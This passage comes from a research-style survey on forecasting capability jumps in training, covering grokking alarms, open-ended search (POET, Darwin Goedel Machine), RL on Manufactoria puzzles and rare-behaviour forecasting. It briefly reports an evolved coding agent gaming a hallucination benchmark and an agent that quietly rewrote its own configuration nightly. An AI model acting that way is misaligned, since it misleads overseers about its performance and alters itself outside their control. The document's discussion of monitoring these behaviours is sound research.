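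Several promising signals have failed because of false alarms. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tests a measure of how closely each unit in the network has tuned itself to a single frequency, as the trigonometric solution requires. In transformers, the measure crossed its alarm threshold before grokking in nearly every run that grokked, but it also crossed the threshold in all seven runs that never did. In a simpler type of network, it triggered an alarm even when the training answers were random and there was nothing to generalise.

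Howe (2026) designed the experiment in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* to include such comparisons. It tracked induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. Induction depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous word. In 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds, this component formed a median of 975 training steps before induction appeared, about 15% of the run. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the models just as accurately but gave only 50 steps of warning.

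Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, because their text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers, and the alarm never went off in these models. Howe then designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous word was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn induction. Also requiring an early sign of copying removed the false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the models that did learn induction.

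Howe provides the strongest evidence in this group that an internal measurement can give advance warning, but the warning depends on knowing which component comes first, and nobody knows that for an unforeseen strategy. The LLC does not require this knowledge, but Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition in advance.

The mouse would be a good subject for such a test. When the cheese is always in the corner, the mouse gets no reward for learning to look for it elsewhere, so those runs could serve as the equivalent of Howe's blocked models. The LLC would be a leading indicator if it began to climb during corner-seeking only in runs where the mouse later switched to seeking the cheese, but another false alarm if it climbed in both kinds of run.

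## Open-ended search: measuring novelty directly

The LLC summarises an agent's network in one number, without describing what the agent does. Another way to look for strategies that nobody has named is to predict an agent's behaviour from its past behaviour and measure the prediction error. The idea comes from research on open-ended search, in which a program with no final goal keeps producing new designs, problems or agents.

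### A definition based on prediction

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer, which may be a person or a program. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as the checkpoints of a training run. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer predicts artifact number $T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ is the error of that prediction. The system is open-ended to this observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

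It is novel if an observer who stops learning at any point will always meet artifacts later on that are even harder to predict:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the history always improves the prediction:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The example of a television shows why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. Random static is learnable but not novel, because an observer soon learns that every pixel is random, and later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If somebody keeps switching to randomly chosen channels, each may be a surprise, but the earlier channels don't help to predict the next, so the sequence is novel but not learnable.

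Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Go professionals found AlphaGo's policies surprising and improved by studying them, so AlphaGo was open-ended to them. An observer who knew perfect play, and predicted only how often AlphaZero would win against it, would never see anything new. A system can also stop being open-ended. AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, began to show less novelty after about a month. An open-ended system can still miss things, and Hughes and colleagues cite attacks on Go programs that self-play failed to find.

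Behaviour that gets steadily harder to predict would satisfy the definition, even without a sudden change. To detect a capability jump, a developer has to compare the latest prediction error with the usual error.

### An alarm on prediction error

In this invented example, the observer predicts how seekers in hide-and-seek will divide their time among four situations. It uses the simplest possible rule, which is to expect the same shares as at the latest checkpoint it has seen. If it predicts a share $p_i$ for situation $i$ and the true share is $q_i$, its error is the KL divergence

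$$\ell = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The seekers start box surfing just before checkpoint 5.

| Checkpoint | On floor, holding nothing | On floor, holding an object | Off floor, holding nothing | Off floor, holding an object | Prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 24% | 5% | 1% | |
| 2 | 72% | 22% | 5% | 1% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 71% | 23% | 5% | 1% | 0.000 |
| 4 | 69% | 25% | 5% | 1% | 0.001 |
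| 5 | 66% | 22% | 5% | 7% | 0.079 |
| 6 | 64% | 22% | 5% | 9% | 0.003 |

With a threshold of 0.01, the alarm goes off at checkpoint 5. An observer who stopped learning at checkpoint 4 would have an error of 0.079 on checkpoint 5 and 0.121 on checkpoint 6, which fits the novelty condition. Seeing checkpoint 5 cuts the error on checkpoint 6 from 0.121 to 0.003, as learnability requires. This drop also shows that the change lasted and did not come from one odd batch of episodes.

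The alarm's designers didn't have to anticipate surfing, but they did have to record height. If the observer tracked only whether seekers were holding something, its error at checkpoint 5 would be 0.002, and the alarm would not go off.

The threshold also depends on how much data goes into each row. If the shares came from 100 independent moments of play, chance alone would produce errors of about 0.03, compared with about 0.0003 for 10,000 moments. Neighbouring moments in an episode are much alike, so the developer would need to sample from many episodes.

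If an event has never happened before, a predicted share of zero makes the error infinite when it does. A common remedy is to give an event that has not occurred in $n$ episodes a probability of $1/(n+2)$. If it then happens, the observer's surprise, measured as the negative logarithm of that probability, is $\ln(n+2)$. Surprise is therefore greater the longer the event has been absent, rising from 2.5 after 10 episodes to 5.7 after 300.

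This helps a detector but fits the definition poorly, because the extra history has made the prediction worse. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker condition, under which extra history may increase the error with some small probability. This condition still would not cover a run in which the quiet period reliably makes the observer's predictions worse. A system could therefore fail the formal test of learnability because of the kind of late jump that developers most want to catch.

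### Why recording everything does not help

Baker and colleagues found a problem with recording everything, the obvious response to the missing height measurement. The problem appeared in their comparison agents, which used count-based exploration, a method that rewards agents for reaching states they have rarely visited. The team tried three descriptions of the state and trained until the agents' movement statistics settled.

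When the state contained only the boxes' positions on the floor, a single agent explored the arena and moved the boxes a good deal. Movement fell when the team added the boxes' rotation and velocity. It was also well below the first result when the state included everything that one to three agents could observe, with an especially marked drop in box movement. The agents were still seeking novelty, but the larger states let them find it without doing much.

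Simple counting suggests why the definition of a state affects what an agent learns when it is rewarded for reaching new ones. If a state is just the position of a box on a 10 by 10 grid, there are 100 states, and the agent has to push the box around to reach new ones. If it also includes the box's orientation (eight options) and speed (ten options), there are 8,000 states, and the agent can reach many of them by nudging and turning the box on the spot. Including the agent's own position raises the total to 800,000, and the agent can reach most of these by walking around while the box stays still.

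Baker and colleagues also tried random network distillation, which rewards an agent for observations for which one network poorly predicts the output of a second, fixed network. It did only slightly better than counting when the agents used the full observation. Baker and colleagues concluded that count-based exploration in complex environments needs people to pick out the interesting dimensions.

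A monitor that only measures novelty would not change the agents' behaviour, but it would have the same difficulty distinguishing a new strategy from a new combination of trivial details. With 800,000 possible states, ordinary episodes would keep producing new combinations, and box surfing would be one of thousands of them.

Randomness makes this worse. Suppose an agent moves among four situations uniformly at random. If an observer's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each outcome, its average error will be $\ln 4$, or 1.39, at every checkpoint, even if it knows the agent perfectly. The KL divergence used above subtracts this unavoidable part and gives an error of zero. For complicated behaviour nobody knows the unavoidable part exactly, and Hughes and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate. One could estimate it by running the same checkpoint twice from the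 same starting positions. If the two batches of episodes differ by 0.03, a difference of 0.03 between one checkpoint and the next is little evidence that the agent has changed.

Subtracting noise does not remove lasting but harmless changes, such as AlphaZero's preference for one of two equally good replies in the Ruy Lopez, so a measure of novelty also needs a way to identify which differences matter.

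### Enhanced POET: new challenges as a measure

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, judge an obstacle course by its effect on the agents that try to cross it. POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, trains simulated two-legged walkers and invents the courses at the same time. It keeps a population of up to 40 active courses, each paired with an agent, and repeats these steps:

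1. It makes random changes to courses whose agents are doing well enough.
2. It rejects new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current agents, and adds the most novel of the rest. When the population is full, the oldest course goes into an archive.
3. It trains every agent on its own course.
4. From time to time, it tries agents on one another's courses. If a visitor beats the best of the resident's five latest scores, both immediately and after a little training, a copy of the visitor takes over.

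The original version measured novelty by features such as stump height and gap width, so it could recognise only the kinds of difference its designers had listed. The enhanced version runs all current and archived agents on each course, limits extreme scores, and ranks the agents. Two courses are far apart if the agents rank differently on them. A new course's novelty is its average distance from the five most similar courses.

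Suppose three walkers rank A, B, C on flat ground, which the method converts to 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On a slightly rougher course they all score lower but finish in the same order, so its distance from the flat course is zero. On a course with high stumps, C comes first because it walks with one leg raised, a habit that wastes energy on flat ground. The values for A, B and C become −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which puts this course at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.4) from the flat one, so the method detects an important difference without measuring the stumps.

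In a test with the original kind of obstacles, this method produced courses as varied and difficult as the hand-written measure did, but needed about 82% more computation. The extra computation seems worthwhile for a measure that would also work where nobody knows what to list.

A developer could reverse the method and describe each agent by its performance across many situations. Wang and colleagues note that such profiles can be built without knowing how the agents or environments work. In hide-and-seek, a seeker that had learned to surf would improve most in layouts with locked ramps and loose boxes, so its profile would change shape even if its average score moved little. The developer would have to include some layouts of that kind but would not need to know why they mattered.

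To measure whether a run is still inventing, Wang and colleagues use the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A course counts if it meets two conditions:

- It is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every agent the run has produced so far, including archived ones.
- The system eventually solves it.

These conditions exclude courses that old agents can already cross and courses that are impossible. Over five runs of each version, the count for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations because its list of obstacle types was running out. The enhanced version generated its landscapes with small evolving neural networks, and its count was still rising at 60,000 iterations, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which took longer to learn.

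ANNECS is a good measure of whether the search keeps producing new challenges, but a poor alarm for capability jumps. Ten new courses add ten to the count whether the agents solved them with ten small adjustments or one new way of moving. The second condition also delays the count, because nobody can know that a course is solvable until an agent solves it. Transfers between courses might respond faster. If one agent suddenly replaced the agents on a dozen courses, it would probably have learned something generally useful, and a person could then examine how it walks. *Enhanced POET* does not test transfers as an alarm.

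The same experiments show how badly a direct test can underestimate what an open-ended run can achieve. The researchers took 15 courses that POET had solved, one each from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. They gave two standard learning algorithms, including the one POET uses to train its agents, as much computation as POET had spent on each course. Both could solve early courses, but they did far worse than POET on the middle and late ones, even when the researchers started with flat ground and raised the obstacles gradually.

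Agents in an open-ended run could learn a dangerous skill through other tasks that nobody would have thought to use as preparation, even if agents trained directly on that skill had failed to learn it. A developer who relied on direct training as an advance test could therefore wrongly conclude that agents can't learn the skill.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: a record of ancestry

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies open-ended search to programs that write code. Each agent is a language model and the software around it, such as tools for editing files and instructions for approaching a task. The agents improve by rewriting this software, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The system tries changes out, unlike the Gödel machine it is named after, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help.

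It starts with one simple agent and an archive, then runs this loop 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring, though any agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks. Agents that can still edit code go into the archive, and the more promising ones face further tasks.

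Over one run of about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search. That score overstated the improvement, as expected when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores.

The path to the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that did worse than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A monitor that tracked only record scores would have missed both. Agent 24 was particularly important because many later improvements built on it. But an agent's successful descendants can be counted only after they exist, so their number is a late signal of its importance.

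Zhang and colleagues ran the search with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then switched both the original agent and the best evolved one to its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the newer model, the original agent scored 19.0%, about the same as before, while the evolved agent scored 59.5%. Testing the newer model only in the original agent would have shown little or no progress. Developers therefore need to test the combination of model and agent they intend to run, and to repeat the tests when either changes.

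The researchers also used the archive to explain an unwanted behaviour. In a separate experiment, they set the system to reduce hallucination, and one agent scored highly without solving the problem, which they call objective hacking. Because the archive records every agent's parent and code changes, they could trace the behaviour back through the agent's ancestors.

Such a record lets a developer find the cause of a behaviour quickly. If the behaviour persists in every descendant once it appears, the developer can test an agent halfway along the line of ancestors, discard the half that cannot contain the origin, and repeat. A line of 80 ancestors would need only seven tests. The changes are also readable code, whereas the difference between two neural network checkpoints is a long list of numbers. But the search starts only after someone becomes suspicious of a score.

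The record is trustworthy partly because the agents cannot change the procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive. More recent systems have loosened such limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that *Hyperagents* lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which develops its own tools while working on a task. Testing each version before it starts a task would miss changes made during the task, so developers would have to log those as they happen.

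### Control, creativity and what to monitor

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains why this kind of search is hard to steer. A designer has an ideal objective, such as useful and safe intelligence, but the program follows explicit incentives, such as rewards for survival or novelty. The agents it produces may then develop incentives of their own. Biological evolution's explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, yet it produced people who use birth control. The designer of an open-ended system is much like the regulator of an economy, who can change the rules but does not choose the products.

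Tight control of an open-ended search may prevent useful inventions as well as harmful ones. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know how to resolve this trade-off and offer few firm recommendations. Their most practical proposal for monitoring is to run a search for a while, split it into several copies with different random seeds, and see how far the copies diverge. If they all find the same strategies, earlier runs are a good guide to later ones.

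The copies could also give advance warning. If a developer runs five copies beside the main run, and all six runs are equally likely to be the first to find a new strategy, there is a five in six chance that a copy finds it first. This would take six times the computation, the lead might be short, and somebody would still have to notice the strategy in the copy.

They also propose automatic methods for interpreting unfamiliar networks, and benchmarks for safe search. In one benchmark, a program would have to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. They warn that researchers may tailor their methods to such benchmarks.

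Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety research must come before anyone deploys open-ended agents. Their main reason is that a test at one moment says little about a system that keeps changing. They write $R_t(A)$ for the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from artifact $A$. A safety certificate fails if, for some later times $t' < t^*$,

$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \varepsilon$$

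where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable level. The general point is sound, but the formula describes a danger that the observer can already foresee at time $t$. An artifact that seems harmless in advance and proves harmful when it appears would be worse, and the formula does not cover it. Novelty alone does not imply harm either, as thousands of strange obstacle courses demonstrate.

A reported incident supports continuous monitoring better than the formula does. An agent running on the OpenClaw software set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. According to the report that Sheth and colleagues cite, people noticed the resulting change in behaviour two weeks later. Comparing the file daily with an approved copy would have cut the delay to a day at most, without measuring novelty.

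They propose layered oversight, in which a monitor that uses little compute checks every artifact and passes suspicious ones to more capable models or to people. If a system produces 10,000 artifacts a day and the monitor flags 1%, people have 100 to examine. They never see a dangerous artifact that the monitor misses, so the monitor needs high sensitivity more than precision.

Sheth and colleagues also propose running a second open-ended system that looks for harmful artifacts, and intervening if the main run comes close to one. This could reveal dangers that nobody had imagined, much as a separately trained attacker found the weakness in KataGo. But judging closeness requires a measure of distance, and the count-based experiments show that results depend heavily on which details the measure includes. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting novelty and complexity as well, so that a system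 does not produce things faster than people can understand them.

They acknowledge the objections that too much caution would hold back useful work, that present systems are too weak to do great harm, and that open-ended systems may be uncontrollable. The objection about weakness is convincing for simulated walkers but much less so for an agent with access to somebody's email. The objection about control goes too far, since a developer who cannot predict an agent's next strategy can still restrict its access or stop the run.

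Hughes and colleagues put more weight on the benefits. They argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, because it would need to discover things not in its training data. They add that such discoveries could also help people manage the risks. They want safety research to proceed alongside open-endedness research. They think the two goals largely coincide, because once people can no longer understand what a system produces, it is no longer learnable to them, and therefore no longer open-ended to them.

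Training continues past that point, however. According to the paper that proposes the definition, AlphaZero eventually becomes too strange for an average Go player to learn from but keeps improving. Developers can use the definition to recognize when they can no longer follow a system, but it does not keep the system understandable.

For monitoring, Hughes and colleagues want systems that explain their discoveries and alert people to unexpected ones that may be important. They also note that researchers can measure open-endedness by testing how well people predict a system. A developer could ask staff to write down what the next checkpoint will do in a set of situations, let them study recent episodes, and ask again. The written answers would show whether anyone had anticipated a new strategy. If studying the episodes stopped improving the predictions, the staff would know they no longer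 understood the agent, even if its scores looked normal.

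## Language models: long failure, then sudden success

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a language model something it could not do at all beforehand. On one kind of programming problem from DELTA, a collection they created, the model failed for hundreds of training steps, then quickly learned to solve nearly all of the problems. Before the jump, staff trying to predict the next checkpoint's performance would have had little evidence to use.

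### Problems the model never solved

The problems come from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured marks. Some factory parts remove the mark at the front of the tape and route the robot according to that mark's colour, and others add a mark to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing these factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions. In the main family, called HAS, the factory must accept robots whose tapes contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

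The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, has 4 billion parameters. It solved none of the HAS test problems, even with 128 attempts at each.

Ordinary reinforcement learning could not improve the model. The training method, GRPO, has the model write 16 programs for each problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If one program passes every test and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is about 0.06 and training reinforces the successful program. If all 16 earn 0, no program is better than average and the model learns nothing.

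Sun and colleagues therefore began with a warm-up in which a program's reward was the share of tests it passed. On its own, this reward stopped improving the model after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. But it gave the model enough of a start for them to switch to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the rate rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved all the test problems. At the reported speed of 1,000 steps in about three days, those 450 steps took about 32 hours.

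Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but the model was failing on its training problems too, whereas the networks that grokked modular addition had already fitted their training data.

The same thing happened with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family. On a different task, which was to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, the original model's success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. It needed no warm-up for this task because it could already solve a few of the easier problems.

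Several training choices affected whether and when the jump came. Practising on some related puzzles could replace the warm-up. Models that first learned to recognise other colour patterns went on to master HAS, but models that first learned to treat colours as binary digits and compare numbers did not, although those puzzles were about equally hard. Showing the model its earlier successful programs made the jump come sooner but slowed improvement afterwards. Adding feedback about failed tests also made the jump come sooner, but training became less stable.

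The jump was sudden but not unanticipated, because the researchers were training for this skill and checked every program for it. An average score could still have hidden it. If the 742 HAS training problems were part of a mixture of 50,000, going from solving none of them to solving all of them would raise the average by only 1.5 percentage points. Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking the problems that a model never solves.

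### Whether the score creates the jump

Researchers had already argued about sudden improvements in language models, mostly by comparing models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that were absent in small models and present in large ones. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on one set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters.

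Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, its chance of completing the whole task is $p^{10}$.

| Success per step | Average steps correct | Success on the whole task |
| --- | --- | --- |
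| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |

The model improves by the same amount in each row, but scoring only finished tasks shows almost no progress and then a rapid climb. A small test makes the climb look even sharper, because a model with a 0.1% success rate has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 problems.

Multiple-choice questions can produce a similar effect. Suppose a model's probability for the correct one of two answers goes from 0.30 to 0.49 to 0.51. A score that depends only on which answer has the higher probability goes from 0 to 0 to 1. The squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.26 to 0.24, so most of the improvement comes before the score changes.

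Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in a large set of benchmarks appeared under either multiple-choice grades or exact matches with the right answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test problems, even the small models did better than chance under the original score.

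Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and called it incomplete. They found that small models already assigned higher probability to correct answers on six tasks where their scores had not yet improved. But they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise, or to explain why the quality of the intermediate steps would suddenly improve.

All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the reported jumps, but not all of them. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) later tested language models on two multiple-choice benchmarks using a continuous score, the probability of the correct answer. The scores still stayed flat for a stretch and then improved sharply.

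The jump in full success matters even when performance on the individual steps improves smoothly. A seeker that completes nine tenths of the steps in box surfing still cannot see over the shelter wall. But because the steps improve smoothly, anyone measuring them has a chance to anticipate the jump.

### When partial credit gives a warning

Developers can measure the steps only if they know what they are. In hide-and-seek, a developer who had thought of box surfing could have counted how often seekers completed each of its steps, and the counts might have risen before the whole manoeuvre became common. Without the idea of box surfing, the developer would have had no reason to treat these events as related.

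Even for a known task, partial credit can be an unreliable early warning of a capability jump. DELTA's tests check whether a factory sorts particular robots correctly, and a badly designed factory can get many of them right. The share of tests passed rose on HAS, which the model later mastered, but it also rose on PREPEND, a harder family where no program ever passed every test.

A better score would reward parts of the solution that are useful only in combination, such as remembering how much of a colour pattern has already appeared. But to design it, someone would have to understand the solution before the model found it. Measuring the probability a model assigns to a complete correct answer has the same limitation, because the developer must already have that answer.

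### Repeated sampling as early warning

A developer can look for rare complete successes, without knowing the steps involved, by having a checkpoint try the same task many times. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$, known as pass@*k*. At a success rate of 0.1%, one try will almost never reveal the skill, 64 tries will reveal it about 6% of the time, and 3,000 tries will reveal it about 95% of the time.

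The following invented run shows how much warning this could give. The success rate rises tenfold every 100 training steps.

| Training step | Success rate | Chance of a success in 64 tries | Chance of a success in 3,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 6% | 95% |
| 200 | 1% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 10% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 3,000 tries, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing the skill at step 100. With 64 tries, the chance doesn't reach 95% until about step 266. In this run, ten times as many tries gives the warning about 100 steps earlier, so each further gain takes much more compute than the last. If the success rate went straight from zero to 10%, extra tries would give no advance warning.

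Reinforcement learning already produces many attempts. Each step in the main DELTA experiments used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 768 programs. Four steps provide slightly more than 3,000 attempts, though these are spread over many problems. If 0.5% of programs passed every test, about four would pass at each step. That would look like zero on a chart from 0% to 100%, but a count or a logarithmic scale would show whether the rate was rising.

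Sun and colleagues report only that the success rate was below 1% during the 450-step wait, so it is unclear whether the rate climbed steadily. If it did, simply counting successes could have given many hours of warning.

Repeated sampling depends on an automatic check that can recognise success. Lucky guesses are a particular problem when answers are short. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a model that guessed at random would have a 95% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 3,000 tries. Programs that pass a thorough set of tests are better evidence of capability.

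If nobody has specified an outcome to check for, even a million tries may contain a new strategy without anyone noticing it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from fewer queries

Some behaviours are too rare for a developer to find by sampling at a practical scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how often such behaviours will occur when a model answers many more queries than its developers have tested.

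For each query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour, called the elicitation probability. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds, their method assumes that for large *n*

$$-\ln Q(n) \propto n^{-c}$$

where *c* is a constant estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test. For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The value of $-\ln Q$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, one query in 10,000 will exceed 0.2% and one in 100,000 will exceed 1.7%. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries might never have seen the behaviour, but could expect it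 to occur in wider use.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

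In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of a particular harmful sentence directly from the model's outputs. This method can detect a probability of one in a million without sampling millions of answers, but it doesn't count answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers and searched for a keyword, and the forecasts remained accurate.

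The forecasts apply to a fixed model receiving more queries and do not predict what the model will learn by the next checkpoint. They also assume that future queries resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability as a live measure of how close a deployed model is to an undesired behaviour. A developer could extend this to training by repeating the calculation at each checkpoint, but would still have to specify the behaviour first.

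### Predicting a skill by training for it early

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when a language model would acquire a skill during its initial training on text. They took checkpoints that did no better than chance on a task and trained each one further on examples of the task, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models began to improve on the task at an earlier stage of initial training than models given only a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples made the improvement begin even earlier.

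They modelled the relationship as

$$E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Here *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *E* is the loss at which performance starts to rise above chance. The loss, which falls during initial training, measures how badly a model predicts text. The researchers estimated *k*, $\alpha$ and *C* from weak checkpoints fine-tuned on different amounts of data. They then set *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict when the skill would appear without fine-tuning.

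The table shows how much further in training compute they could predict the start of improvement.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Compute at the start of improvement, relative to the models used for the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

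If a run used compute at a steady rate and a skill appeared on day 40, a forecast with a fourfold lead could be made on day 10, and one with a 1.9-fold lead on day 21. Both would give useful warning, but the largest leads are for the most successful forecasts. On GSM8K, one forecast made between two successful ones narrowly missed the researchers' accuracy target.

They also predicted that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest available model had 70 billion, so they could not check the prediction.

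Applying the method to reinforcement learning would require a measure that tracks progress as reliably as text-prediction loss does in initial training. Reward might not work, since it stayed near zero for hundreds of steps in DELTA. Fine-tuning also requires examples of the skill, so developers can use it to test for a danger they have thought of but not to discover a new one. If fine-tuning fails to produce a skill, that is only weak evidence that other training won't produce it. In POET, direct training could not solve obstacle courses that open-ended search had solved.

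Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning makes skills appear earlier. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability that is already there. The same uncertainty affects repeated sampling, which can give early warning of a skill only if the model already uses it occasionally.

### Does reinforcement learning create new strategies?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning methods mainly make a model's existing strategies more common. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts on one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32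 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version.

In a separate experiment, the model's first-attempt success rate on training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell. Training made the model more reliable on some problems but less likely to find rare solutions to others.

Lucky guesses do not explain most of the original models' successes. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems the models solved. For one set of school mathematics problems, the original model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems they checked.

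They also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the original model. Perplexity, their measure, is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

where *x* is the problem and $y_t$ is token *t* of an answer with *T* tokens. The trained model's answers had low perplexity, like those that the original model was most likely to write. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that the original model already contained the same reasoning.

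That evidence is weaker than the results from repeated attempts. The perplexity test used only two problems, and an average over many tokens can hide one decisive step. If the original model assigned one crucial token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a million instead of nearly 1, perplexity would rise by only about 1.4%, so the answer would look ordinary even though the model would almost never take that step.

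DELTA is the clearest evidence on the other side, because the original model failed in all 128 attempts at each problem and the trained model solved every problem. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, another 2025 experiment with unusually long reinforcement learning. They say it expanded what a model could solve on tasks where the original did badly, particularly puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions.

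Failing 128 times does not prove that a solution has zero probability, only that it is rare.

Both sides can explain why ordinary reinforcement learning stalled on HAS. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning give the model no reward to learn from. DELTA's warm-up rewarded partial success. Yue and colleagues mostly studied models trained with all-or-nothing rewards, so their results do not show that a different reward would have the same limits.

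Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. If a model succeeds at each of ten steps 10% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in ten billion tries. Raising the success rate on each step to 90% would let it complete the task about 35% of the time. The model would have learned no new step, but it would now use a strategy that sampling the original model would almost never have found.

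By October 2026, the evidence suggested that training affected different tasks differently. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics and compared them with the originals. Most often, as Yue and colleagues had also found, the trained models succeeded more on the first attempt but less within 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, one trained model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

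The effect also depended on the training problems. Adding programming problems to the mathematics problems reversed it on one programming benchmark, so a developer cannot assume that a similar run will widen or narrow a model's abilities in the same way.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods one model used before and after training. They collected 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions and grouped the answers by method with a language model's help. After training, the average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question.

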